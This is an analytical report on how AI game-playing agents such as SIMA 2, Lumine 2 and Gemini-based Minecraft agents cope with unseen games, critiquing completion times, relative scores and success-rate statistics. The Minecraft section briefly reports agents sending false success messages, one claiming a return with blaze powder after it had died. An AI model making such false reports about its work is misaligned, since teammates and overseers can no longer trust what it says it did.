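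Lumine 2 finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a big-budget role-playing game, in 23.7 hours, and that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. It also finished the story of Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion that was absent from its training. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the release, says that 14 of the 35 games tested were unseen, with hours of progress in each. The unseen games include Honkai: Star Rail and a new action game, Phantom Blade Zero.

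Lumine 2 also performs well in Black Myth: Wukong, where Lumine got stuck. Zou doesn't list the game among the unseen ones, so Lumine 2 probably trained on recordings of it. If so, the improvement shows only that recordings of a game help an agent play it. Lumine 2 also has a newer base model and a longer memory, so comparing it with Lumine can't isolate the effect of the extra games.

### How unfamiliar the unseen games were

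The table lists the main tests of these agents in new settings, apart from Lumine 2's unseen games.

| New setting | Agent | What the training covered | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liyue, a later region of Genshin Impact | Lumine | The same game's controls, menus and combat | Mountains, enemies, characters and puzzles |
| Phantom Liberty | Lumine 2 | Cyberpunk 2077, most likely | Story, characters and a city district |
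| Wuthering Waves | Lumine | One game with similar controls and combat | World, characters and visual style |
| Honkai: Star Rail | Lumine | One game with similar menus and some shared keys | Turn-based combat and closed-off areas |
| Black Myth: Wukong | Lumine | Real-time combat in one game | Realistic graphics, vanishing indicators and harder fights |
| Four browser games | Game-TARS | Hundreds of other games, plus the rules in the prompt | The games themselves |

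Most of these settings closely resemble the training games. Honkai: Star Rail comes from the makers of Genshin Impact, according to the App Store listing for *Zenless Zone Zero*, another of their games. That helps explain the familiar menus and keys.

Phantom Blade Zero is harder to classify. Takahashi's *Phantom Blade Zer0 hits 4M sold in three days* (2026) reported its first sales on 2 November, only about a month before the Lumine 2 paper appeared, so the model can have learned very little about how the game plays. But TechNode's *Phantom Blade Zero to launch on Sept 9 2026* (2025), written before the release was delayed, describes a third-person action role-playing game with boss fights. That genre is the most heavily represented in NitroGen's collection and includes several of the other games that Lumine 2 plays.

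Supporters of broader data can fairly reply that their case relies on commercial games resembling one another. An agent that copes with any new action role-playing game is useful even if all such games are similar. The disagreement is partly about which new games the agent is meant to play. Training on 134 games may already prepare it well for popular releases in well-covered genres, but these results provide much less evidence that it could handle a factory-building game or a world with newly invented rules.

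An expansion makes a weaker test than a new game. Phantom Liberty brings new places and a new story, but the player moves, shoots and uses menus much as before, so it doesn't count as a held-out environment if the agent trained on Cyberpunk 2077. Lumine faced a similar test in later regions of Genshin Impact. The agent talked to new characters as successfully as in Mondstadt, because names float above their heads. It did somewhat worse at collecting new objects, which it had to recognise by sight, and at fighting enemies whose attacks it didn't know. The team left out puzzles because they often depend on mechanics specific to a region, so the comparison didn't cover the new rules that are most likely to make an agent fail.

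### What completion times hide

Finishing a 20-hour story is strong evidence that an agent can carry out a very long sequence of actions and eventually get past every obstacle the story requires. A benchmark of ten-second tasks can't show this. But a completion time doesn't show how often the agent failed along the way, and Faisal writes that the published material on Lumine 2 gives no success rates or retry counts for individual games.

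Retries matter because story games usually let a player who dies try again from a recent point. Suppose an agent wins a fight one time in ten and each attempt takes five minutes. On average it will need ten attempts, or 50 minutes, which would add less than 4% to a 23.7-hour run. On a test that counts successes, as SIMA 2's tests do, the agent would score 10% for the same fight. Lumine's seven hours in Honkai: Star Rail include the lost boss fights and the lowered difficulty, which readers know about only because its developers described them.

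Human times are also only a rough benchmark. Faisal compares Lumine 2's time in Cyberpunk 2077 with an average of about 27.3 hours from HowLongToBeat, a website that tracks how long games take to finish. Some people listen to every conversation and explore, while others go straight to the next objective, so beating the average may reflect haste as much as skill. Completion times also depend on starting conditions. Lumine finished the second and third acts of the Mondstadt story in 4.7 hours on an account that the team had prepared so that level requirements wouldn't block it. Lumine 2 began with a fresh account and took 14.3 hours to finish the whole story.

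A game's main story also tells the player what to do. Genshin Impact shows a golden marker at the next destination and explains each new mechanic on screen when it first appears. Lumine depended heavily on the marker. In Liyue it once switched the marker off by accident, continued as if the marker were back on, and wandered for about two hours. An agent that has to put out a campfire in ASKA gets an instruction but perhaps no hint about which key to press, so success in a guided story may not carry over to such a task.

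Even developers who rely on recordings don't expect them to be enough. Lumine's team wants to add reinforcement learning during play because learning only from recordings limits the agent's ability to surpass people. Zou writes that controlling the character is no longer the main bottleneck for Lumine 2, and that its recurring failures suggest weaknesses in memory and in-context learning (using information from the current session without retraining).

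A small experiment with an early version of Lumine supports this diagnosis. Told to collect iron ore, the agent succeeded 40% of the time. Told to hit the ore and pick up the pieces that fell, it succeeded every time. It already had the skills and lacked only the knowledge that this is how to collect ore. Knowing the rule isn't always enough, though. When the task was to collect an object floating on water, explaining how to freeze the surface and walk out to it raised success only from 0% to 20%. But for the ore, one sentence immediately gave the agent knowledge that might otherwise have taken many more hours of recordings to teach.

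## The case for adapting during play without retraining

Lumine learned to collect iron ore from a sentence its developers supplied. A person new to Genshin Impact would hardly need that sentence. They would hit the ore, see pieces fall out, pick them up and do the same with the next ore they found. The human novices in SIMA 2's tests learned new games this way within two or three tasks. On a third view of the problem, this is the ability agents lack. An agent should notice what just happened, remember it and use it without being retrained first.

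In-session adaptation means changing behaviour during play through memory, reasoning or written programs, while the model's weights stay the same. If an agent in ASKA finds the key that puts out a campfire, the practice loop has to train a new version before the discovery has any effect. An agent that adapts during play can use the key at the next campfire, after a single success. But it has to judge for itself which key press worked and keep the discovery in its memory.

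Retraining may also weaken an agent's reasoning. Bolton and colleagues found that the fully trained SIMA 2 scored lower than the original Gemini model on standard tests, by 15.4% in competition mathematics, 19.5% in graduate-level science and 8.4% in coding. They consider these losses modest. But an agent needs reasoning to work out unfamiliar rules, so more training on key presses could make it worse at adapting. Bolton and colleagues don't report whether practice in ASKA lowered these scores further.

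### A stronger model that gives the instructions

SIMA 2's small, fast model reasons less well than larger ones, so Bolton and colleagues paired it with the slower Gemini Pro. While SIMA 2 plays, Gemini Pro looks at the recent video at regular intervals and sends SIMA 2 an instruction in ordinary language. Gemini Pro also writes a summary each time and receives it back at the next interval, so it keeps its notes even if the older video is no longer in view.

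In one demonstration, the user told the agent, "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". When the user then asked for the item with the smallest key number, the agent said it would equip the one with the largest. SIMA 2 on its own tends to follow the latest instruction over what the user said earlier. The pair also played 21 questions, exploring the world and asking about an object the user had in mind. Another time, the user gave them a diagram of how to build a campfire, and they gathered the materials, found the campfire in the build menu and placed it.

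This design lets developers switch to a newer Gemini model without retraining SIMA 2. But the *SIMA 2* paper presents only demonstrations and gives no success rates for Gemini Pro and SIMA 2 working together. In each demonstration, the user supplied the crucial information through an instruction, a diagram or answers to questions. The demonstrations therefore show that a written summary can carry information forward, but not that the pair can discover how an unfamiliar object works. Gemini Pro would also have to turn any such discovery into an instruction that SIMA 2 could carry out.

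### What a longer memory is worth

Developers can also give the acting model itself a longer memory, as Lumine 2's did, but more frames take longer to process. At Lumine's rate of five frames a second, ten minutes of play produces 3,000 frames.

Much simpler games show more clearly how much memory helps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs reasoning tests for AI systems. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the game waits for each move. The player is not told the controls or the goal. The designers also avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make the games unlike existing ones, so the player has to experiment.

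The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a* actions, its score for that level is:

(*h* / *a*)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels, which combine rules from earlier ones, count for more. The test rewards an agent for learning the rules of a new game from very little experience, which is what adapting during play requires.

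The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the leading models scored between 0.10% and 0.50% in March 2026. By 17 November, ARC Prize's results table listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. This score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

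According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup, or "provider adapter", also keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. Both setups use the same weights, so the 30-point gap comes from how the system manages memory.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older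 material instead, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI tested its own model on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. But when ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on games it doesn't publish, the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a compact shorthand that the model made up as it played. The model used it in its notes to remember where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. One note gave the turn number, the player's position and direction, and the fact that the player was carrying nothing. On the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

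That baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. The foundation had ten people try each game and required at least two to finish it, so its report that humans can solve all the games means that some people can solve each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

The rise in these scores from under 1% to 100% came mostly from newer models with different weights, some of which may have trained on similar puzzles. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests. For example, Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. To limit the problem in ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps the scored games private and makes them unlike the public ones. So the results show that a model can learn a new puzzle game without retraining on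 it, but this ability still comes from earlier training.

### Playing by writing programs

An agent can also store what it learns as code. In another ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote one that compared the model's predictions with what happened, which helped it notice when it had a rule wrong.

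Faldor and colleagues tried this approach in an October 2026 Minecraft run. They put four agents, each controlling one character, into a newly generated world on Easy difficulty. The agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model with no special training for the game. Their one paragraph of instructions about Minecraft gave the goal, defeating the Ender Dragon, but no strategy.

An agent acted by writing a short JavaScript program, for example to walk somewhere and mine all the iron nearby. The Mineflayer code library ran the program and returned the character's position, health and possessions as text, along with any errors. The agent then wrote its next program. Half of the programs ran for less than about 34 seconds. Because the program controlled the character from moment to moment, a fairly slow model could play a game that runs in real time.

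The team defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then the agents had written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. Using the models cost about $520 at introductory list prices.

The agents adapted throughout the run. Nineteen minutes in, one of them warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. All four agents wrote programs with a helper function containing the fix, 655 programs in total. One agent's discovery therefore helped the whole team almost at once, with no change to the model's weights. The agents also saved notes in files, including places, dangers and lessons, so they would still have them after the system condensed their conversations.

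One argument for retraining is that an agent otherwise forgets its new skills when the session ends. Saved notes could weaken this argument, because the agent could read them at the start of the next session. But Faldor and colleagues describe a single session, so they don't show how well this would work.

The fight with the dragon shows how slow adaptation can be. It lasted nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts they wrote rules for themselves, such as approaching the dragon only while it was perched. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one. The crystals are a well-known part of this fight, so they were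 very probably in Gemini's training data. But that information was of little use until an agent connected it with what was happening in the game.

Notes and messages can also be wrong. One agent's program reported a success that hadn't happened, and the agent corrected the message two minutes later. One second after burning to death, another agent reported returning with twelve blaze powder, an ingredient the team needed, and a teammate noticed the contradiction. The team caught these errors, but an agent playing alone might act on a false note for hours.

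Faldor and colleagues list several limits of the run. Mineflayer reports exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, even behind solid rock, and gives access to the dragon's internal state. An add-on plans the character's routes. Easy difficulty makes monsters less dangerous. The team described only one run, so the method's success rate is unknown. Above all, Gemini already knew a lot about Minecraft and Mineflayer. The developers say that the run doesn't test whether the model can play a game it has never seen.

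### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

Because the Minecraft agents used Mineflayer, they didn't have to control a character through the screen. Gemini models without gameplay training did this badly, with success rates of 3.2% and 7.0% in SIMA 2's training games despite considerable work on the prompts. Bolton and colleagues conclude that controlling a character is a separate ability that a model has to learn through training.

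This is a serious objection to relying on a general model alone, although the figures date from 2025. Some of the tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, which even experienced players struggled to meet, so the scores may partly reflect slow responses. General models have since become better at operating games through the screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. It also beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But neither game requires quick movement through a 3D world. Faldor and colleagues, who used a much newer Gemini model, still write that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder" than what their agents did.

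| Result | What the model received | How it acted | What this shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro with SIMA 2 | Video of the game | Instructions to an agent using keyboard and mouse | Written summaries can guide an agent that already knows how to act |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A grid of coloured cells | A few keys and clicks, with no time pressure | A model can work out unfamiliar rules from a small number of moves |
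| Minecraft run | Exact information about the world, as text | Programs using Mineflayer | Agents can reuse lessons for more than a day in a game they know from their training data |
| Gemini without gameplay training | The game screen | Keyboard and mouse | General knowledge alone didn't give 2025 models control of a character |

Developers could train an agent once to control characters, as SIMA 2's developers did, then keep its weights fixed while it adapts to each new game through memory and reasoning. This plan doesn't require a model without game training to play a 3D game, so the low scores of Gemini models without that training are not evidence against it. Gemini Pro with SIMA 2 comes closest to this plan, but it is the design for which the developers published no success rates.

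Adapting during play would probably help most when the agent lacks a fact, such as which key puts out a fire, and less when it lacks a physical skill. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack before the deer runs away. An agent could write down the rule about the wind after one failed hunt, but the note wouldn't make its attack faster or more accurate. SIMA 2 still struggles with combat even in the games it trained on, partly because the movements are difficult.

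## How agents perform on first entering an unseen game

The better an agent does when it first enters a new game, the less it needs practice, more recordings or a better memory. Google DeepMind's tests of SIMA 1 in 2024 and SIMA 2 in 2025 give very different impressions of how well agents do at this point. In 2024, agents did nearly as well in a world they had never played in as agents trained only in that world. In 2025, SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 in both of the unseen games the team scored, but it probably still failed at least four out of five attempts in Minecraft.

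### SIMA 1 with one world left out

Abi Raad and colleagues ran their test in seven environments, three of them built for research and four of them commercial games. For each one, they trained an agent on all their other environments and then tested it in the one it had missed. They compared this zero-shot agent with a specialist, which had trained only on recordings from the test environment, and expressed every result relative to the specialist's:

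relative score = (agent's success rate ÷ specialist's success rate) × 100%

In Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), the zero-shot agents scored roughly 90% on average. The main SIMA 1 agent, which had also trained on the test environments, averaged about 165%. An agent that received no instructions averaged just above 30%. It behaved sensibly but aimlessly, for example by gathering resources when the task was to walk somewhere, and an agent can complete some tasks that way by luck.

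A score of 90% is weaker evidence of transfer than it sounds, because the specialist was easy to match. It had learned from one environment's recordings, and the main agent beat the specialists in all seven environments. The zero-shot agents did only about 55% as well as the main agent (90 ÷ 165). Even with plenty of recordings from other games, adding recordings of the test game nearly doubled an agent's success. The main agent's lead over the specialists still supports training on broader data, because that lead came from recordings of other games.

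A relative score also doesn't show the underlying success rate. If a specialist succeeds at 30% of its tasks, an agent with a relative score of 90% succeeds at 27%. Real rates could be about this low. On a selected set of No Man's Sky tasks, the main agent succeeded 34% of the time, although it had trained on the game. Expert players succeeded 60% of the time, and the agent without instructions 11%.

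The zero-shot agents were better than the specialists at common skills, such as going down a hill or grabbing an object of a given colour, which work much the same way in most games. The specialists had practised these skills in only one game, but were better at the interactions peculiar to it. How the two compare on average therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a test with more walking and less crafting favours the zero-shot agents.

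The zero-shot agent did especially well in WorldLab, one of the research environments, and Abi Raad and colleagues give three reasons. Many of the WorldLab tasks test general skills, because the team uses them as quick checks during development. WorldLab also runs on the same engine as the other research environments. Finally, some of the specialist's recordings came from older versions of WorldLab that behaved differently, so the specialist was poorly prepared for the test.

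Goat Simulator 3 is the cleanest test because SIMA 1's vision components had never processed images from it. The zero-shot agent performed comparably to the specialist there too, so its success didn't depend on having seen the game's graphics. But the team had relatively little data for this game, so the specialist had less to learn from. The team also trained only one copy of each comparison agent, so small score differences may be due to chance.

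SIMA 1 was trained mostly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. The test shows that short, common actions transfer well between games, but it provides much less evidence about longer tasks or tasks that depend on one game's rules.

### SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft

Bolton and colleagues reported SIMA 2's success rates without comparing them to a specialist's. In Minecraft, the agent attempted each of the 50 MineDojo tasks from 15 random starting configurations, for 750 attempts in total.

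SIMA 2 outperformed SIMA 1 by more than 10% in both ASKA and Minecraft. This must mean percentage points, because SIMA 1 completed only two of the 50 Minecraft tasks, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. Even if it had succeeded at both every time, its success rate would have been 4%, so a relative gain of 10% would be trivial. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could generally do only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it.

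SIMA 2 could do considerably more than SIMA 1. In Minecraft, it gathered coal, cobblestone and logs, and fought zombies, skeletons and spiders. In ASKA, it found its way through menus it had never seen by reading the text on the buttons. The developers suspect that SIMA 1 struggled in Minecraft partly because the game looks so abstract and partly because its tasks require specific knowledge of the game, which SIMA 2 has from Gemini.

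The developers give the success rates in the two games only on a chart. The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* reports higher figures, with SIMA 2 completing 45 to 75% of tasks in the new games and SIMA 1 completing 15 to 30%. These figures can't be right for Minecraft. SIMA 1's rate there was at most 4%, and SIMA 2 completed only 26 of the 50 tasks at least once, so its rate could not have exceeded 52%.

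The Decoder's figures may be for the games SIMA 2 trained on, where its success rate was about double SIMA 1's. In those games, SIMA 2 came close to experienced players under the same time limits. It was weakest at combat and gathering resources, which make up much of what the MineDojo tasks require.

### What completing 26 of 50 tasks means

The developers call this "a substantial portion of the tasks", but they don't define "completed". Suppose it means that the agent succeeded at least once in its 15 attempts. If the agent has a chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that it completes the task is:

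1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵

An agent that succeeds on only 5% of its attempts at a task has about a 54% chance of completing it at least once in 15 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁵). If it had the same 5% chance per attempt on all 50 tasks, it would complete about 27 of them on average, almost exactly SIMA 2's result.

| Chance of success on each attempt | Chance of at least one success in 15 | Tasks completed out of 50, on average |
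|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 7 |
| 2% | 26% | 13 |
| 5% | 54% | 27 |
| 10% | 79% | 40 |
| 20% | 96% | 48 |

The count of 26 tasks alone is compatible with an agent that fails 19 out of 20 attempts. SIMA 2's success rate could be as low as 3.5%, or 26 of 750 attempts, if it succeeded exactly once on each of the 26 tasks.

The margin over SIMA 1 implies that SIMA 2 succeeded more than 10% of the time. If that chance were the same for every task, the agent should have completed about 40 tasks, but it completed 26. Its successes must therefore have been concentrated in some tasks, while others were very hard or impossible for it. The agent may be fairly dependable at gathering logs, for example, but never succeed at something else a user asks for.

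The agent may be able to do some of the other 24 tasks. If it had a 10% chance of completing a task, it would fail all 15 attempts about 21% of the time. Fifteen attempts per task are too few to distinguish tasks it can't do from tasks it occasionally completes.

### How people did on their first try

Bolton and colleagues recruited novices as a human baseline, which helps show whether an agent's low success rate reflects a weak agent or hard tasks. The novices received written instructions on the main mechanics and controls, but no advice on particular tasks. They succeeded at roughly 19% of a representative set of 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% of a set of 25 ASKA tasks.

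The tasks were hard for a newcomer. The developers conclude that SIMA 2's first-time performance is "approaching" that of a person new to the game. If that means it was still somewhat lower, SIMA 2 succeeded in about 10–19% of its attempts in Minecraft and 10–32% in ASKA. These ranges are approximate, partly because the novices tried only some of the tasks. On a separate list of ASKA tasks, which Gemini scored, SIMA 2 initially passed less than a quarter.

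The range for Minecraft also suggests that "completed" did not mean succeeding in most of a task's 15 attempts. That would have required at least eight successes on each of the 26 tasks, or about 28% of all 750 attempts. SIMA 2's range of 10% to 19% is about 75 to 142 successes, an average of roughly three to five for each of the 26 tasks. A 28% success rate would also be well above the novices' 19%, and the developers would hardly have described the agent as approaching the novices' level.

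The novice figures come from very few tasks, because people stop being newcomers after two or three. Someone who found the build menu while trying to make a shelter already knows where it is when the next task is to build a campfire. SIMA 2's weights stay the same throughout the test, so all 750 of its attempts can be first attempts. Getting that many first attempts from people would take hundreds of recruits.

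Bolton and colleagues don't report how many attempts the novices made. If each task was a single attempt, the results would be 3 successes out of 16 in Minecraft and 8 out of 25 in ASKA. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result. For a measured rate *p* from *n* attempts, the 95% range is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

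For the novices' 3 out of 16 in Minecraft, *p* is 0.1875 and the range runs from about 7% to 43%. For their 8 out of 25 in ASKA, it runs from about 17% to 52%. The two ranges overlap a lot, so the novices' results don't show that ASKA's tasks are easier than Minecraft's. The comparison with SIMA 2 is also uncertain. If the agent succeeds at 15% of the Minecraft tasks, its success rate could be twice a typical novice's or only about a third of it. The ranges would be narrower with several novices on each task.

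Bolton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison, because people and agents failed in different ways. People more often ran out of time, while the agent explored badly. Another minute would probably be enough for a person who knows what to do but is slow with unfamiliar keys, but it may not help an agent that searches in the wrong direction. In the training games, experienced players did better when the team removed the time limits, and novices might gain even more.

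SIMA 2 and the novices also started with different knowledge. The novices had their written instructions, and the developers don't mention giving SIMA 2 the same text. But SIMA 2 could draw on Gemini's knowledge of Minecraft, while a person who has never played it may know little about crafting a pickaxe. The novice baseline is best used to judge how hard the tasks were. SIMA 2's failure rate of 80% or more in Minecraft is less bad than it sounds, since people who play video games also failed about that often on their first try.

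### What the team saw in generated worlds

In photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, SIMA 2 could find its bearings, understand instructions and go to particular points of interest. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2*, calls the agent's adaptability there "unprecedented". The team observed the agent's behavior but didn't publish success rates for its first visits.

The agent's navigation skills evidently still work when the world looks like a photograph instead of a game. Only the pictures were new, though, because Genie 3 responds to a keyboard and mouse as a game does. The developers suggest that these skills might eventually transfer to a physical robot that a person could steer with a keyboard and mouse. A robot would add delays, slipping wheels and other physical problems that a generated street may not have.

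It's also hard to say how reliable SIMA 2 was, because the team chose which worlds and attempts to show and reported no comparison with SIMA 1 or with people in the same worlds. SIMA 2 clearly had room to improve, since its scores on many Genie 3 tasks later rose by 25 points or more out of 100 when it practised there.

The team also observed SIMA 2 in The Gunk, where a person instructed it through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the story, including parts that used the game's unfamiliar suction tool. The team again published no success rate.

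### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

SIMA 2 is a better agent than SIMA 1, even though SIMA 1's relative score of 90% in unseen environments is far higher than any plausible success rate for SIMA 2 in ASKA or Minecraft. SIMA 1's 90% is a percentage of a specialist's score, while SIMA 2's success rates are percentages of all its attempts. The 2025 tests were also harder. Bolton and colleagues made the rules for success stricter and added many more tasks that consist of several instructions in a row, where failing any step fails the whole task. An agent that completes each step 70% of the time completes three in a row only 34% of the time. The same SIMA 1 agent scored lower on the new tests than on the old ones.

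Other teams measure different things altogether.

| Test | What the result counts | Conditions that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 1 in a left-out environment | Success relative to a specialist | Mostly short, simple instructions |
| SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft | Share of attempts that succeed | Time limits, and no practice in the game |
| *NitroGen* in a left-out game | Relative gain over a model without the broad training | Further training on the new game |
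| Lumine 2 in unseen games | Hours of progress, and whether it finished a story | Repeated attempts at the same obstacle |
| Gemini 4 agents in Minecraft | One completed game | Programs instead of a screen and keyboard |

*NitroGen* reports a relative gain of up to 52% in unseen games. That could mean a rise from 10% success to about 15%, or from 50% to 76%, so we can't tell from the gain alone how well the agent plays. Zou reports Lumine 2's progress in unseen games as a number of hours, which doesn't measure how often it failed.

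Even results from the same game can be impossible to compare when agents have different tasks, controls and time limits. The Gemini 4 agents that Faldor and colleagues tested finished Minecraft in October 2026, less than a year after SIMA 2 failed most of its attempts at much smaller tasks in the game. The newer model is no doubt more capable, but its agents also controlled the game through a code library and could keep trying for more than a day, while SIMA 2 had to work from the screen and finish each task within a time limit.

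## Why new objects and new mechanics defeat zero-shot transfer

SIMA 2's results in unseen games were uneven. In ASKA, it found a campfire but had to practise before it could put one out. Much of the difference probably comes from what the agent had to learn for each task. It coped when a familiar object only looked different in a new game, but had more trouble when the object was unfamiliar or the game had rules that its training games lacked.

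### What a newcomer has to learn

| What is new | Example | What the agent has to learn | SIMA 2 before any practice in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The look of a known object | ASKA's campfire | That this shape is a campfire | Found it and walked up to it |
| The object itself | ASKA's rain collector | Which shape the name refers to | Reached it reliably only after practice |
| The action | The Gunk's suction tool | Which button to press, and how | Worked it out from words on the screen |
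| A chain of rules | ASKA's crafting menu | How several unfamiliar steps fit together | Struggled |

The campfire required no new fact about ASKA, but the rain collector may have. The task on the team's ASKA list, "Go closer to the rain collector", involves only walking, but the agent has to know what the collector looks like. It could be a barrel, a stone basin or a sheet stretched over a frame, and an agent that guesses wrong will walk to the wrong object. Bolton and colleagues include walking to the rain collector and to a workshop hut among the things the agent learned through practice. Practice may also have taught SIMA 2 where to look for the collector, so its early failures needn't all have been failures of recognition.

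Putting out the campfire is the reverse case, in which the agent knew the object but not the key.

ASKA's crafting menu combines several of these problems. Crafting in a survival game usually means gathering the right materials, opening the right menu, choosing an item and sometimes completing a further step. SIMA 2 got through some of ASKA's other menus by reading the buttons, but that evidently wasn't enough for crafting.

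Chains of rules are hard because a player who fails may not know which step was wrong. Suppose crafting an axe takes four steps, with five plausible options at each. If the game shows after every step whether the choice was right, testing the options one by one takes at most 20 attempts. If it shows only whether an axe appears at the end, there are 5⁴ = 625 sequences to try. Most menus give partial feedback, for example by greying out items the player can't make yet.

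### Rules that the agent can read

SIMA 2 cleared two areas of slime with the suction tool in The Gunk, and on the way it scanned objects to analyse them, climbed ledges and jumped over gaps. The tool was as new to the agent as putting out a campfire in ASKA, so the two tasks should have been equally hard.

SIMA 2 could use the tool because the game displayed the words ABSORB and HOLD, from which it reasoned that it had to hold down the left mouse button to absorb the slime. It already knew how to hold a mouse button and only needed to learn from the prompt what doing so would do. An agent without Gemini's grasp of language would have had to discover this by accident.

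Some rules are therefore much easier to transfer than others, even if both are equally new. If the screen spells out a rule, the agent can learn it by reading, which language models do very well. Otherwise the agent has to get the rule from somewhere else, such as a guide the model read during training, a hint from the user or its own experiments. Users can include such hints in their instructions. Bolton and colleagues note that SIMA 2 accepts pictures as part of an instruction, including pictures from a game's wiki, and Lumine's developers told their agent how to collect iron ore.

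The comparison between The Gunk and ASKA is suggestive but loose. A person gave SIMA 2 instructions in The Gunk, so it never had to work out that it should clear the slime. The team also ended the test early, at the "Campsite" checkpoint, although it thinks the agent could have gone further. Games tend to explain their controls in the opening minutes and expect players to remember them, so this section probably had the most on-screen help. Running it again with the prompts covered would show how much they mattered.

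### What training on other games adds

If new mechanics are the main obstacle, broad training should help a lot with skills that most games share and very little with the peculiarities of a new one. *NitroGen* tests this most directly. Its developers left one game out of the 40,000-hour collection, trained a model on the rest, and then trained it further on a limited amount of play from the missing game. To measure what the other games contributed, they compared it with an identical model trained from scratch on the same recordings of the missing game, with the same amount of computation.

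The developers did this for two games, a 3D action role-playing game and an isometric roguelike, which is seen at an angle from above and has levels that change on every attempt. The broad training improved task completion by 25% in the role-playing game and by 10% in the roguelike, averaged over different amounts of data from the new game. The developers think the broad training helped less in the roguelike because its look and mechanics are rarer in the collection.

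For the role-playing game, they also broke the gain down by type of task, using 30 hours of play from the new game.

| Type of task | Relative gain from broad training | If the model trained from scratch completed 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Combat | 52% | About 61% |
| Navigation | 25% | 50% |
| Game-specific tasks | 5% | 42% |

The last column is only an illustration, since the real starting rates may have differed between the three types. We would expect this pattern if fighting and navigation are much alike in all such games, while a mechanic unique to one game has to be learned there. The developers conclude that game-specific mechanics "still require targeted training on the new environment".

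That conclusion goes a little beyond the result. Both models trained on 30 hours of recordings from the new game, which may have taught both of them its special mechanics fairly well and left little for the broad training to add. The breakdown by task also comes from a single game, and the test measures fine-tuning (further training on a new task), not zero-shot play.

Still, SIMA 1's zero-shot agents showed the same pattern when Google DeepMind compared them with specialists. The two experiments used different agents, games and comparisons, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

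### Which differences between games do the damage

"Game-specific" can refer to many kinds of difference between games. In *IPR-1*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these by collecting 1,000 games and labelling each by features such as viewpoint, genre and the physics it depends on. Of these games, 863 are old console games, 134 run in a web browser and three are commercial games (Portal 2, Astroneer and Minecraft), so probably few of them are 3D worlds like those SIMA 2 plays.

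The agent's two main parts are a vision-language model that proposes several actions and a second model that predicts the result of each. The agent then takes the action with the best predicted result. It learned partly from short recordings of human play, about four minutes per player for each game, and partly by reinforcement learning on the predicted results.

The team trained this agent on games with one value of a feature, such as viewpoint, and tested it on games with another. According to the supplement to *IPR-1*, the earlier training helped when the games differed in viewpoint, genre or "causal mechanism", meaning rules such as losing health when hit or gaining points by collecting things. It often hurt when they differed in physics, such as gravity or inertia, or in how often and how precisely the player has to act. The developers attribute the harm to strong habits from the old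 games that conflict with the new ones.

So some unfamiliar rules cause more trouble than others. The idea that coins are good and spikes are bad seems to carry over to new games, but an expectation about how far a character slides or jumps can be worse than none. Lumine made a similar mistake when it jumped uselessly in Honkai: Star Rail. Mouse sensitivity, walking speed and the reach of a tool also vary from one 3D game to the next, and no on-screen prompt explains them.

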